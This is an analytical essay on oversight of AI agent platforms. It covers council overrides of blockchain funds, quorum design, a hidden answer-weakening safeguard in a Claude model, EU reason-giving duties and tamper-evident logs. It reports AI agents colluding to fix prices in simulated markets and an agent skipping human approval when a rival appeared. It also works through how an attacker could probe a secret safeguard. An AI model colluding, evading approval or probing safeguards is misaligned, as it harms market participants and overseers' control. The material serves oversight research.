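On 8 May a federal court in New York let the DAO vote on moving the ETH to Aave LLC, a US company, on condition that the ETH stayed under restraint after the move. The court left open whether the ETH could go to the recovery effort. By then the preliminary vote had passed, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order*. Because of the court's order, Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's amended *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) replaced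 the shared wallet with one that Aave LLC controlled. Even if the vote succeeded, Aave LLC could not pay anyone without the court's permission. The recovery plan included borrowing replacement funds in the meantime.

The research group L2BEAT, explaining its vote in favour in the *[Constitutional] AIP* voting thread, denied that this set a precedent for courts controlling the DAO, arguing that the court had not ordered anyone to vote for the transfer. That is true, but delegates had only two choices, and a vote against the transfer would have left the ETH frozen. They could not vote on whether the council had been right to freeze it, so deciding what to do with the money did not amount to ratifying the freeze.

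The council used the power again six months later, on 30 October 2026, to move 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports. Binance asked for the assets back and offered the council an uncapped indemnity of its own. On 18 November an Abu Dhabi court issued an injunction naming the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties holding frozen assets.

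CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December, 160.6 million ARB had voted to return the assets, more than the required 150 million. Voting was due to close two days later, and any transfer would come at least 18 days after that. ARB holders can vote with their tokens, and the frozen tokens equalled almost half the threshold. Freezing them was sensible because the thief might otherwise have voted with them, but a council with this power could also freeze its critics' tokens to stop them from voting.

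### How this applies to agent platforms

An agent platform's operator can have much the same power without a blockchain. If its servers hold customers' balances and pass on their agents' messages, the operator could update the software to make a payment or accept a deal in an agent's name. A rule that covers only freezes and removals wouldn't prevent this. The operator should need the same approval for a software change that affects one customer's agent as for an override.

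The risk of abuse is greater on a private platform because customers usually see only what the operator shows them, whereas anyone could inspect Arbitrum's temporary code and see where the ETH went. The attackers' address also had no known owner whom the council could safely consult, but an operator that knows an agent's owner can often freeze first and ask for an explanation within hours.

Automatic expiry also needs care. If Arbitrum's freeze had ended after a week, the attackers would have got the ETH back. But an indefinite freeze isn't acceptable when the owner may be innocent. For suspected stolen property, a platform could require the council to refer the case to a court or arbitrator by a deadline, and to return the property if it misses that deadline. For an agent that has only behaved oddly, the freeze can expire automatically.

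### How many approvals should an override need?

A quorum is the number of members who must approve before a body can act. A higher quorum makes abuse harder, but it also makes legitimate action harder. For 12 independent members who each have probability p of being in some condition, the chance that at least k of them are in it is:

P(at least k) = the sum, for i from k to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

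C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i members from 12. If each member is available with probability 0.9, at least nine are available 97 percent of the time. If each is corrupt with probability 0.1, the chance that at least nine are corrupt is about 1.7 in 10 million. The chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.4 percent, so a council that needed only five approvals would be far easier to capture.

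Honest members also make mistakes. The last two columns below apply if all 12 members vote and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | Enough members available | Enough members corrupt | Justified freeze approved | Mistaken freeze approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 230 | 99% | 28% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1 in 20,000 | 88% | 4% |
| 9 | 97% | 1 in 6 million | 49% | 0.2% |
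| 11 | 66% | 1 in 9 billion | 9% | 0.002% |

With these fairly unreliable members, a nine-vote rule prevents almost every mistaken freeze but blocks half of the justified ones. Exactly nine members of Arbitrum's council voted for the freeze, so one more refusal would have left the attackers with the money. Members could do better after discussing the evidence, but then their votes would no longer be independent.

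The 97 percent figure is also too optimistic if some available members are corrupt, because under a nine-vote rule any four members can block an action by refusing to sign. If each member has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, independently, a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, then each is both honest and available with probability 0.81. If corrupt members always refuse, the council can find nine willing signers only 82 percent of the time.

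Excluding members with a conflict of interest can also leave too few to approve an override. Suppose three of the 12 own agents that compete with the suspect. If the rule still requires nine votes, all nine remaining members must be available, which happens only 39 percent of the time. If the requirement drops to seven of the nine, about the same proportion as before, enough members are available 95 percent of the time. The rules should specify in advance how many votes are needed after exclusions, or name substitutes, because otherwise members have a reason to overlook conflicts.

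A sensible platform would use different quorums for different actions. Two of three reviewers on duty could freeze an account for a day, for example, while extending the freeze would need seven of twelve council members. Giving away the owner's money would need approval from a separate body.

### When one failure reaches every member

The tiny corruption figures depend on the members failing independently. In practice, members may use the same signing software, work for the same investor or fear the same government. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in shared software lets an attacker sign for everybody. The chance of nine bad signatures is then at least 1 percent, about 60,000 times what it would be if members failed independently. This holds even if each member's overall risk is still 10 percent, and a council of 100 would be no safer against the same flaw.

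Availability has a similar limit. If the council's only messaging service fails in one emergency out of 20, the council can assemble in at most 95 percent of emergencies, however low the quorum.

Members can also rely on the same bad information. Arbitrum's council members debated at length, but they all relied on code that contributors had prepared, and law enforcement helped to identify the attackers. If a tip like that is wrong, nine careful people may approve the same mistake. To make the votes more independent, a platform can choose members from different organisations, have them use different signing tools, and ask at least one to check the evidence at its source. It could also assign one member to argue for the agent's owner, who usually isn't there.

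### AgentCity's separation of powers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) describes a design for an economy in which agents belonging to many owners share work, with rule-making, execution and judgment given to different parties. The agents propose and vote on the rules for each task, and write them as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts. Humans judge disputes, and every agent has a registered owner who bears the consequences of what it does.

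Humans write the founding contracts and set the minimum quorums and the thresholds at which software automatically freezes a suspicious task. Agents cannot change these rules, but they can set a task's budget, deadline and quality standard. In the paper's words, agents control "what work gets done" but not the rules for evaluating them.

A human adjudicator can override the system through a protocol with four requirements. Suppose an adjudicator wants to cancel a payment:

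1. She must be on the register of adjudicators and have no conflict of interest in the case.
2. The override must fall within the limits on how often adjudicators may use this power.
3. She must sign the request, so that others can attribute it to her.
4. The system must record her reason.

This would fill some of the gaps in Arbitrum's procedure. A use limit is especially helpful because it restricts the damage from a stolen key and makes adjudicators save the power for cases that matter. The conflict check can catch only the interests that the register records. AgentCity links each agent to an owner, but an adjudicator may have shares in a company that owns a rival agent, or a friend who works there. A corrupt adjudicator with a valid key could also meet all four requirements with a false reason, so a platform would do well to add a quorum for serious overrides.

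Ruan and Zhang hold that if each agent is accountable to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole economy will behave as humans want. The advertising example from the multi-agent off-switch game gives some reason to doubt this. In that example, each agent would have waited for human approval if it had been alone, but launched its campaign once a rival was present.

AgentCity's voting method could help a council choose the least forceful measure. Its agents rank all the options, and an option that beats every other one in head-to-head comparisons wins. Suppose 12 council members must choose between removing an agent, freezing it and warning its owner:

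| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Remove | Freeze | Warn |
| 4 | Freeze | Warn | Remove |
| 3 | Warn | Freeze | Remove |

If members vote only for their first choice, removal wins with five votes, although seven of the 12 like it least. In head-to-head votes, the freeze beats removal seven to five and the warning nine to three. A council could use the rankings to pick a measure and still require a quorum to approve it.

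Both authors work for NetX, which has a financial interest in this kind of system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) promotes NetX's own blockchain and its $NETX token as the basis for an economy of agents. This interest is a reason to ask whether a platform needs a blockchain for the design, though it doesn't make the design wrong. An ordinary company could require registered adjudicators, signed requests and recorded reasons in its own software. A public blockchain mainly makes it harder for that company to change the rules or records unnoticed.

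There is little evidence yet that AgentCity works. Its abstract describes a pre-registered experiment (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance) with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a pool of resources, but gives no results. The experiment is meant to test how agents divide work, make rules, follow their owners' goals and cope with growing numbers. Even good results on all of these would not show whether human adjudicators use their overrides well.

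### Do enforced rules work better than written instructions?

*Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, offers some experimental evidence on a related question. Its agents ran competing companies and chose how much to produce. Companies in such a market can raise the price if they all produce less.

In an invented example, two companies have no costs, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces about 33 units and earns about 1,111. If they collude, each produces 25 and earns 1,250, about 139 more per round. If an enforcer catches collusion half the time, a fine above 278 makes it unprofitable on average.

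The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, agents faced only the market's incentives. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a public set of rules defined violations, penalties and ways to return to good standing, and software applied the penalties when it found evidence of coordination. Each condition ran 90 times across six combinations of AI models.

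Enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50 percent of runs (about 45) with no governance to 5.6 percent (about five). They also lowered the average score on the researchers' collusion scale from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban alone produced no reliable improvement.

These results are good evidence against relying on instructions to prevent collusion, at least for the models and market in the experiment. The third condition worked, but it combined public rules, detection and penalties, so the comparison can't separate the effect of publishing the rules from the effect of enforcing them. Collusion would also be harder to detect on a real platform, because the agents trade many products, the operator doesn't know their costs, and two sellers may cut output for innocent reasons.

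The experiment also tested rules for agents, not for the people who override them. Human council members care about their reputations and can face lawsuits, so a written policy may restrain them more than a prompt restrains a model. But even under a policy of impersonating only thieves, Arbitrum's council would still be technically able to impersonate anyone. To enforce the policy, Arbitrum would need a restriction that nine council members could not remove by themselves.

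## When, if ever, may an intervention be hidden?

Anyone watching the blockchain could see Arbitrum's council move the stolen ether, and the council published an explanation within a day. Other interventions leave no visible trace. An owner who doesn't know that somebody altered an agent's work can't object, switch to another service or warn the people who relied on the result. Anthropic built a hidden intervention into Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, shortly before the Commerce Department's order.

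### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety tests and restrictions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the outcry to a statement on page 13. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original paragraph, whose examples included designing AI chips and building systems to train a model across many machines.

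Fable 5 also had restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but these were visible. If a request triggered one of them, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered and the user saw a notice. For frontier development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. It named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see.
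- Steering vectors are numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a company can then apply to selected requests.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to roughly 30 percent of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times as much, the share would have been about 3 percent. An agent can make hundreds of requests in a single job, so even at 3 percent, almost every long job would have included some weakened answers.

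*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

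Howard's objection points to a conflict of interest, since Anthropic competes with the companies it wanted to slow down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the restriction, that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. It also notes that Anthropic's terms already ban customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Both reasons could justify a restriction, but neither explains why users shouldn't know about it. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic may keep competitors from using its model this way, but calls the company's original approach a serious mistake.

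Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised, but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and software that called the model directly would receive a refusal with a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

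### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had made a different choice in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent risky requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Legitimate security work could trigger the switch, as could work unrelated to security.

OpenAI began rerouting requests before most of its programs could notify users. At first, only a test version of its command-line program showed a notice that another model had answered, and the company promised to add the notice to its other programs within days. Customers who connected their own software could find the model's name in their request logs, but few people read an agent's logs while its work looks normal.

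Even with late notices, switching users to GPT-5.2 was less harmful than secretly weakening answers. A customer who found GPT-5.2's name in a log could look up how well that known product performed, but had no such reference for a deliberately weakened Fable 5. OpenAI also let users report mistakes and regain the newer model by verifying their identity. However, some of its checks applied to whole accounts, and it planned to replace most of them with checks on individual requests.

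### Why keep an intervention secret?

Anthropic's main argument for hiding the safeguard was that people can probe a visible one. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, the company said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake), and release the model sooner. After making the safeguard visible, Anthropic warned users to expect more false positives.

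*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes a probing method, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that keeps rewriting a forbidden request and uses the filter's response to guide each new version. When refusals are visible, the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt failed, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognise.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to forbidden, and wants to find the first one the filter blocks. If every block is visible, the attacker can test the middle version, discard half the list and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

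Suppose the filter secretly weakens answers instead. A full answer solves the attacker's test problem 60 percent of the time, and a weakened one solves it 40 percent of the time. The attacker needs about 130 attempts to be 99 percent sure which kind of answer one version gets, or about 1,300 to test all ten versions. Secrecy makes probing take 130 times as many requests, but a large AI company can easily send 1,300. An ordinary user with one question won't run any tests, so secrecy may fool honest users more reliably than determined attackers.

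A commenter on the post made a similar point about Chinese developers. But another replied that someone who had never seen Fable 5's full ability at AI research might struggle to recognise a weakened answer. In the example, this attacker wouldn't know that a full answer should succeed 60 percent of the time. Secrecy therefore protects more when a model is new and nobody outside the company knows how well it normally performs.

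The argument about false positives depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a narrow hidden filter wrongly weakens the answers to 10 requests in 100,000, and a wider visible filter wrongly diverts 100. The hidden filter does less harm overall only if each of its mistakes is less than ten times as harmful as each of the visible filter's. A user who sees no notice may spend months building on a bad answer, when a notice would often have let them try another model within minutes.

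Outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about visible filters have helped Anthropic improve them. After the reversal, one of its commenters was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

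Secrecy is easier to justify when an overseer is investigating a particular suspect. If a marketplace tells a seller that it suspects money laundering, the seller can empty the account, delete messages and warn accomplices. Partly for this reason, US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported the customer's transactions as suspicious. The need for secrecy may also end once the investigators have secured the money and the evidence, whereas the danger that someone will probe a safeguard for weaknesses never ends and could justify keeping the safeguard secret forever.

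An investigator usually doesn't need to falsify anything. The marketplace's operator can watch the seller's transactions secretly, then freeze the account when money is about to leave. The seller will notice the freeze, but by then the money is safe. The operator can still withhold the names of other suspects and the signals that led to the discovery.

### What a hidden intervention does to research

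Researchers can't measure a model properly if its developer secretly changes the answers. Even visible restrictions make measurement difficult. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Because the refusals were visible, testers could report both figures and readers could choose the relevant one.

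Another test, Agents' Last Exam, shows what testers can learn from a visible switch. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 percent of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards sent to it. The combined rate was 22.0 percent. Assuming that rate is an average over all tasks, about 15 percent of them went to Opus 4.8. If the weakening had been hidden, testers would have seen only the 22.0 percent and might have taken it for Fable 5's true ability.

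The hidden safeguard also discouraged work it might never have affected. Safety researchers study how models learn and how training changes them, which can closely resemble frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that its writer and several friends in the field hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the filter. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports another complaint, that users had paid for answers the company had deliberately made worse.

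A published description of how a model should behave is less useful if the company can secretly override it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to act, promises that Claude will either try its best or make clear where it is holding back. Anthropic could have trained the model to do this perfectly and still broken the promise with a filter outside the model.

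Forethought warns that a company could use the same tools on one political party's supporters or a single person, and that governments might pressure it to do so. Forethought is describing what is technically possible, with no evidence that a company has done it. But the risk is a good reason to decide in advance who may order such changes.

### How one weakened answer passes through three agents

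On an agent platform, a weakened answer can harm people who never used the model. Suppose Clara's company wants to train a small model that predicts crop yields. She isn't competing with any AI company, but she plans to use 50 rented machines, which resembles frontier development.

1. Clara's research agent, which runs on Fable 5, asks how to divide the training between the machines. The hidden safeguard flags the request by mistake. Fable 5 returns a plan that works but takes 20 days, when its best plan would have taken 12.
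2. A consultant's budgeting agent multiplies 50 machines by $100 a day by 20 days, and correctly gets $100,000. It has no reason to question the 20 days.
3. A broker's purchasing agent books the machines under a contract that doesn't allow refunds.

The 12-day plan would have cost $60,000, so Clara loses $40,000. Her training run succeeds, so she may never look for a mistake. If she does, every log will show that Fable 5 answered and that the other agents worked correctly. She might blame her research agent and rate it poorly. Meanwhile, the budgeting agent may use the 20-day figure in estimates for other customers. Anthropic may know that it weakened the first answer, but it can't see the contract that followed.

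Under Anthropic's current policy, the model refuses the request and the research agent's software receives the reason. The software could then ask another model or alert Clara. If she has switched on automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the response records the change. But the budgeting agent gets this information only if the research agent passes it on. A platform could require agents to attach such a notice to any work they hand over, and could send a copy to the principal.

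### The European duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act limits one common kind of hidden intervention. A hosting service, which stores information that users provide, must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts them because it considers that information illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty covers reduced visibility, including a lower place in search results or feeds, as well as suspended payments, services and accounts.

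The statement must describe the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies. It must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground for the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the result. The user must receive it no later than the day the restriction starts.

Article 17 has three main exceptions. The service owes no statement if it doesn't know the user's electronic contact details, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial (essentially spam). The article also doesn't apply when a court or other authority orders the service to act against illegal content. Article 9 covers those orders and lets the authority set a later time for telling the user.

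Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that services now have to explain themselves to trolls and may no longer be able to restrict malicious users secretly. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, agrees that explanations can help spammers and criminals get around a filter, and that giving so many can be expensive. He considers these concerns mostly theoretical for now, because large platforms often fail to give the explanations the law already requires.

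### *Mekić v X*

The first known judgment on this duty came in a small claims case brought by Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic who represented himself. Mekić had a paid account on the social network X. In October 2023 he shared a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. An automated system linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. His name stopped appearing as a suggestion, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines.

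Other users, not X, told him about the restriction two days after the post. He wrote to X and received an automatic reply saying that a specialist might respond "in select cases". X's lawyers did not confirm the restriction until January 2024, after X had reviewed the post, found no violation and lifted the restriction.

X argued that Article 17 covered only restrictions on particular posts, and that it had restricted an account. Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this because hiding an account also hides every post on it. X also claimed that the number of posts made the duty disproportionate. The court found that X had offered no evidence for this and that the law requires more of large platforms. None of X's three messages contained everything that Article 17 requires, and X couldn't prove that one of them had arrived.

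Mekić won a declaration that X had broken its contract, and $1.87 in damages for the days he hadn't received the full service. The court also ordered X to give him a working point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000. In its reasoning, the court found that X had also breached Article 17, but it refused to declare this breach formally because Mekić already knew X's reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) incorrectly reports that the court declared a breach of Article 17.

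A payment of $1.87 won't persuade a large company to send millions of notices. Leerssen cites a Belgian case in which the politician Tom Vandendriessche won €27,279.03 from Meta over wrongful and undisclosed limits on his visibility, though that judgment relied on data protection law. Mekić could prove his case fairly easily because anyone could type his name into the search box. Leerssen notes that a slight demotion in a feed is much harder to prove, and that proving it may require a regulator or auditor with access to the platform's data.

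### When would the duty reach an agent's principal?

Article 17 protects people and companies that use a service, so an agent has no right to a statement of reasons, but its principal probably does. If a marketplace serving the EU ranks an agent's ticket listings lower because it suspects they break the rules, the principal should receive a statement. The marketplace would owe no statement for using a general ranking formula that favours cheaper tickets, or for slowing everyone down when its servers are full.

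The exception for unknown contact details could leave most principals without notice on a platform like Moltbook, where few accounts have a verified owner. It also gives an operator a reason not to ask for contact details. A platform's rules could close this gap by requiring the principal's verified address before an agent may trade. The operator should send the notice to that address, because an agent might ignore a message in its own inbox or fail to pass it on.

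The spam exception also needs care, and is better read as covering only deceptive content, as when one seller runs 500 agents that pretend to be independent customers. The Act's introduction mentions bots as an example of inauthentic use, but every account on an agent platform is supposed to be automated. An operator that treated automation itself as deceptive could avoid explaining almost any intervention.

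Article 17 fits the Fable 5 case poorly. The duty concerns restrictions based on information that the user provided to a host, but Anthropic weakened its own model's answer. A customer might argue that the prompt was such information and that Anthropic suspended part of the service because of it. It isn't clear that a court would accept this argument, or even treat the model as a hosting service.

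The contract claim in *Mekić* may be more useful to someone who bought access to a model. X's terms let it change or stop a paid service at any time without notice, and the court found that term unfair to consumers. A consumer who paid for Fable 5 could make a similar argument. The EU directive on unfair terms protects only consumers, so a company running an agent would have to rely on its contract or national business law.

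### Telling less, or telling later

Anthropic had already tried the compromise of publishing the category of restricted requests but not the individual cases. This let researchers and customers debate the policy, and the company abandoned the policy within a day. If Anthropic had kept the category secret too, the safeguard might have lasted for months. But publishing the category didn't help users tell whether a particular answer was sound, and it led some users to avoid the model even though Anthropic may never have meant to restrict their work.

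How a company publishes the category also matters. In its launch post, Anthropic listed the three visible restrictions and promised to tell users whenever one applied, but it disclosed the hidden restriction only in the system card. Forethought recommends that companies announce such interventions prominently, and suggests a "system spec" that covers the whole service, including any filters around the model. It would also prefer that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions, so that employees can hold them to a clear promise.

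Aggregate figures can show whether a hidden practice is growing. If Anthropic's 0.03 percent had become 3 percent, users would have had good reason to ask why. But a total can hide a targeted attack. On a platform with 10,000 sellers, 0.03 percent is three sellers, and all three might compete with the operator. More useful figures would include the number of principals affected, the largest share of any one principal's requests, and the number of interventions that later proved mistaken. A small platform should publish these figures quarterly, because a weekly report of "one hidden freeze" could alert the suspect.

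Immediate notice to an independent reviewer protects against some abuses that a total would miss. The reviewer could ask why all three sellers compete with the operator and order the operator to stop. But the reviewer hears only the operator's side. In Clara's case, the filter's record would show a request to train a model on many machines, and only Clara could explain that the model predicts crop yields. The reviewer also needs a way to know that the operator has reported every case, and sealed records can help with this.

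The number of hidden interventions can also make it impractical to check every one. If a developer receives 100 million requests a day and secretly weakens its answers to 0.03 percent of them, there are 30,000 cases to check each day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. A reviewer could check a random sample instead. If 300 cases contain no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent, a sample of that size would contain no mistakes only about 5 percent of the time. This could have tested Anthropic's claim about false positives without revealing the filter to users, as long as the reviewer could recognise a mistake from the request alone.

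A court can act as this kind of reviewer. Mekić brought a separate case to see the data X held on him, including its internal moderation notes. X released the notes with large parts blacked out, claiming they contained trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes itself and considered X's objections section by section. X had to show how a particular detail would help users evade the system, rather than point to a general risk that they might.

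In its April 2026 ruling, the court required X to reveal the day of each automated action but let it withhold the exact time, which could show bot operators how fast X's systems respond. The ruling shows that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Dutch government's reply to questions in parliament, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026). The case concerned data protection, but agent platforms could use the same approach. A platform could tell an agent's owner on which day it restricted the agent and under which rule, while keeping the precise trigger secret.

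Delayed notice is better suited to investigations. In the United States, a judge can let investigators search a property without telling the owner at the time if immediate notice could lead to flight, destroyed evidence or similar harm. The investigators must normally tell the owner within 30 days, and a judge must approve any extension. A platform could likewise let a reviewer approve a short period of secrecy for a named suspect and set the date of the notice at the start. The operator would have to present new evidence to extend the secrecy.

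A 30-day delay in telling an agent's owner does little harm if the operator is only watching transactions, but is far more dangerous if the operator is secretly altering the agent's work. An agent that sells 20 answers a day would sell 600 before its owner found out, and by then the buyers may have used them to sign contracts or train other agents. An operator that doesn't want to help with a request should refuse it, or send it to a weaker model and say so.

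There is a narrow case for deception when a suspect is attacking the platform. Security teams sometimes set up a decoy, such as a fake database, and study what an intruder does with it. This is defensible if the decoy is sealed off and its false data can't reach anyone else. On an agent platform, the suspect's agent must not be able to resell the data or pass it to other agents. If the operator can't guarantee this, it should cut off the agent instead.

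When the secrecy ends, the operator should tell the owner what it did, on what grounds, and how to appeal. It should also list the affected messages and transactions. An owner who learns only that "some activity" was restricted last month can't work out which customers to warn.

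## How can a log show that no intervention was concealed?

A well-built log can prove that nobody has changed or deleted its entries, but not, by itself, that the operator recorded every intervention. If an operator weakens a competitor's agent and records nothing, the log will show no sign of tampering. A platform can reduce this risk by preventing overrides from taking effect without a log entry, and by comparing the log with records that the operator doesn't control.

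### What an intervention record should hold

Take the ticket marketplace that suspects a seller's agent of accepting stolen cards. If it blocks the agent's card payments for a day, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 UTC |
| Who acted | Two reviewers on duty, both of whom signed |
| Authority | Override policy, version 6, rule 2 (one-day freezes) |
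| Grounds | Suspected stolen cards; evidence file 77 |
| Target | Agent T-19, owned by seller 882; card payments only |
| State before | Card payments on; $3,400 in pending sales |
| State after | Card payments off; pending sales held |
| Expiry | 4 March, 14:05 UTC, unless renewed |
| Who is told, and when | Seller, by email, at once |

Because the log records the policy's version number, the operator can't rewrite the rule later and claim that it always allowed the freeze. For a hidden intervention, the last field should give the name of the reviewer who approved the secrecy and the date the owner will be notified.

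The signatures should cover the exact action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent emails a file to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that recipient and file. The click proves little, because the agent's own interface recorded it and nothing ties it to a permission. Similarly, two reviewers who approve a one-day payment block haven't approved the agent's removal.

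The "state before" is harder to record when somebody secretly alters an agent's work. An operator that changes a word in a message can keep both versions, but a developer that steers a model's internal calculations, one of the methods Anthropic named for Fable 5, never produces the unweakened answer. The record could instead hold the request, the model version and the steering settings, so a reviewer could run the request several times with and without the steering.

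### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 turns any input into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an operator edits entry 400 of a 1,000-entry log to remove a reviewer's name. The hash of entry 400 no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. The operator can replace the stored hash, but that changes the hash of entry 401, so the operator must also update every later entry.

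A computer can do that almost instantly. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody outside keeps a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash. If an auditor saved the hash of entry 1,000 yesterday, the rewritten chain will have a different hash at that entry.

Hash chains are also a clumsy way to prove that a single entry is in the log. To show a seller that entry 400 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the operator would have to supply data for all the later ones.

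### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the log first hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same for the other pairs, and continues upwards until one hash remains, called the root:

```
                 root
            /            \
        h1234            h5678
        /   \            /   \
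      h12   h34        h56   h78
      / \   / \        / \   / \
     h1 h2 h3 h4      h5 h6 h7 h8
```

Changing any entry changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a different first byte for hashing an entry than for hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a combined pair as an entry.

Suppose a seller wants proof that the log includes entry 3, the record of her own freeze. The operator gives her h4, h12 and h5678, and she does the rest:

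1. She hashes her entry to get h3.
2. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. She combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. She combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

If her result matches the root that an auditor holds, entry 3 is in the log. This inclusion proof took three hashes and didn't show her anyone else's entry. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, which take up only 640 bytes.

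A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, so its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today it has eight. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines the first two and gets yesterday's root. She then combines h56 with h78, combines h1234 with the result, and gets today's root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries haven't changed. If the operator had deleted entry 2, no set of three hashes would produce both roots.

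### Witnesses

An operator could still keep two logs, showing the auditor one that includes a freeze and the seller one that omits it. Each log would pass every test above. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can do this, so they treat each log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses reduce the need to trust the log's operator. Each witness verifies that no existing entry has been changed or removed since its last check, then signs the log's root hash and number of entries. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, describes how a user can check that a quorum of witnesses has signed before relying on an inclusion proof.

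The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses an operator must corrupt to maintain two conflicting versions of the log. If each version needs signatures from k of n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. With a quorum of four, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses, but the log would stall if two witnesses were unavailable. A quorum of two offers no protection, because the operator could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two more.

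Witnesses don't check whether entries are true. In Transparency.dev's example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, the witnesses couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness to an intervention log could likewise sign a root that covers a false reason for a freeze.

### Certificate Transparency

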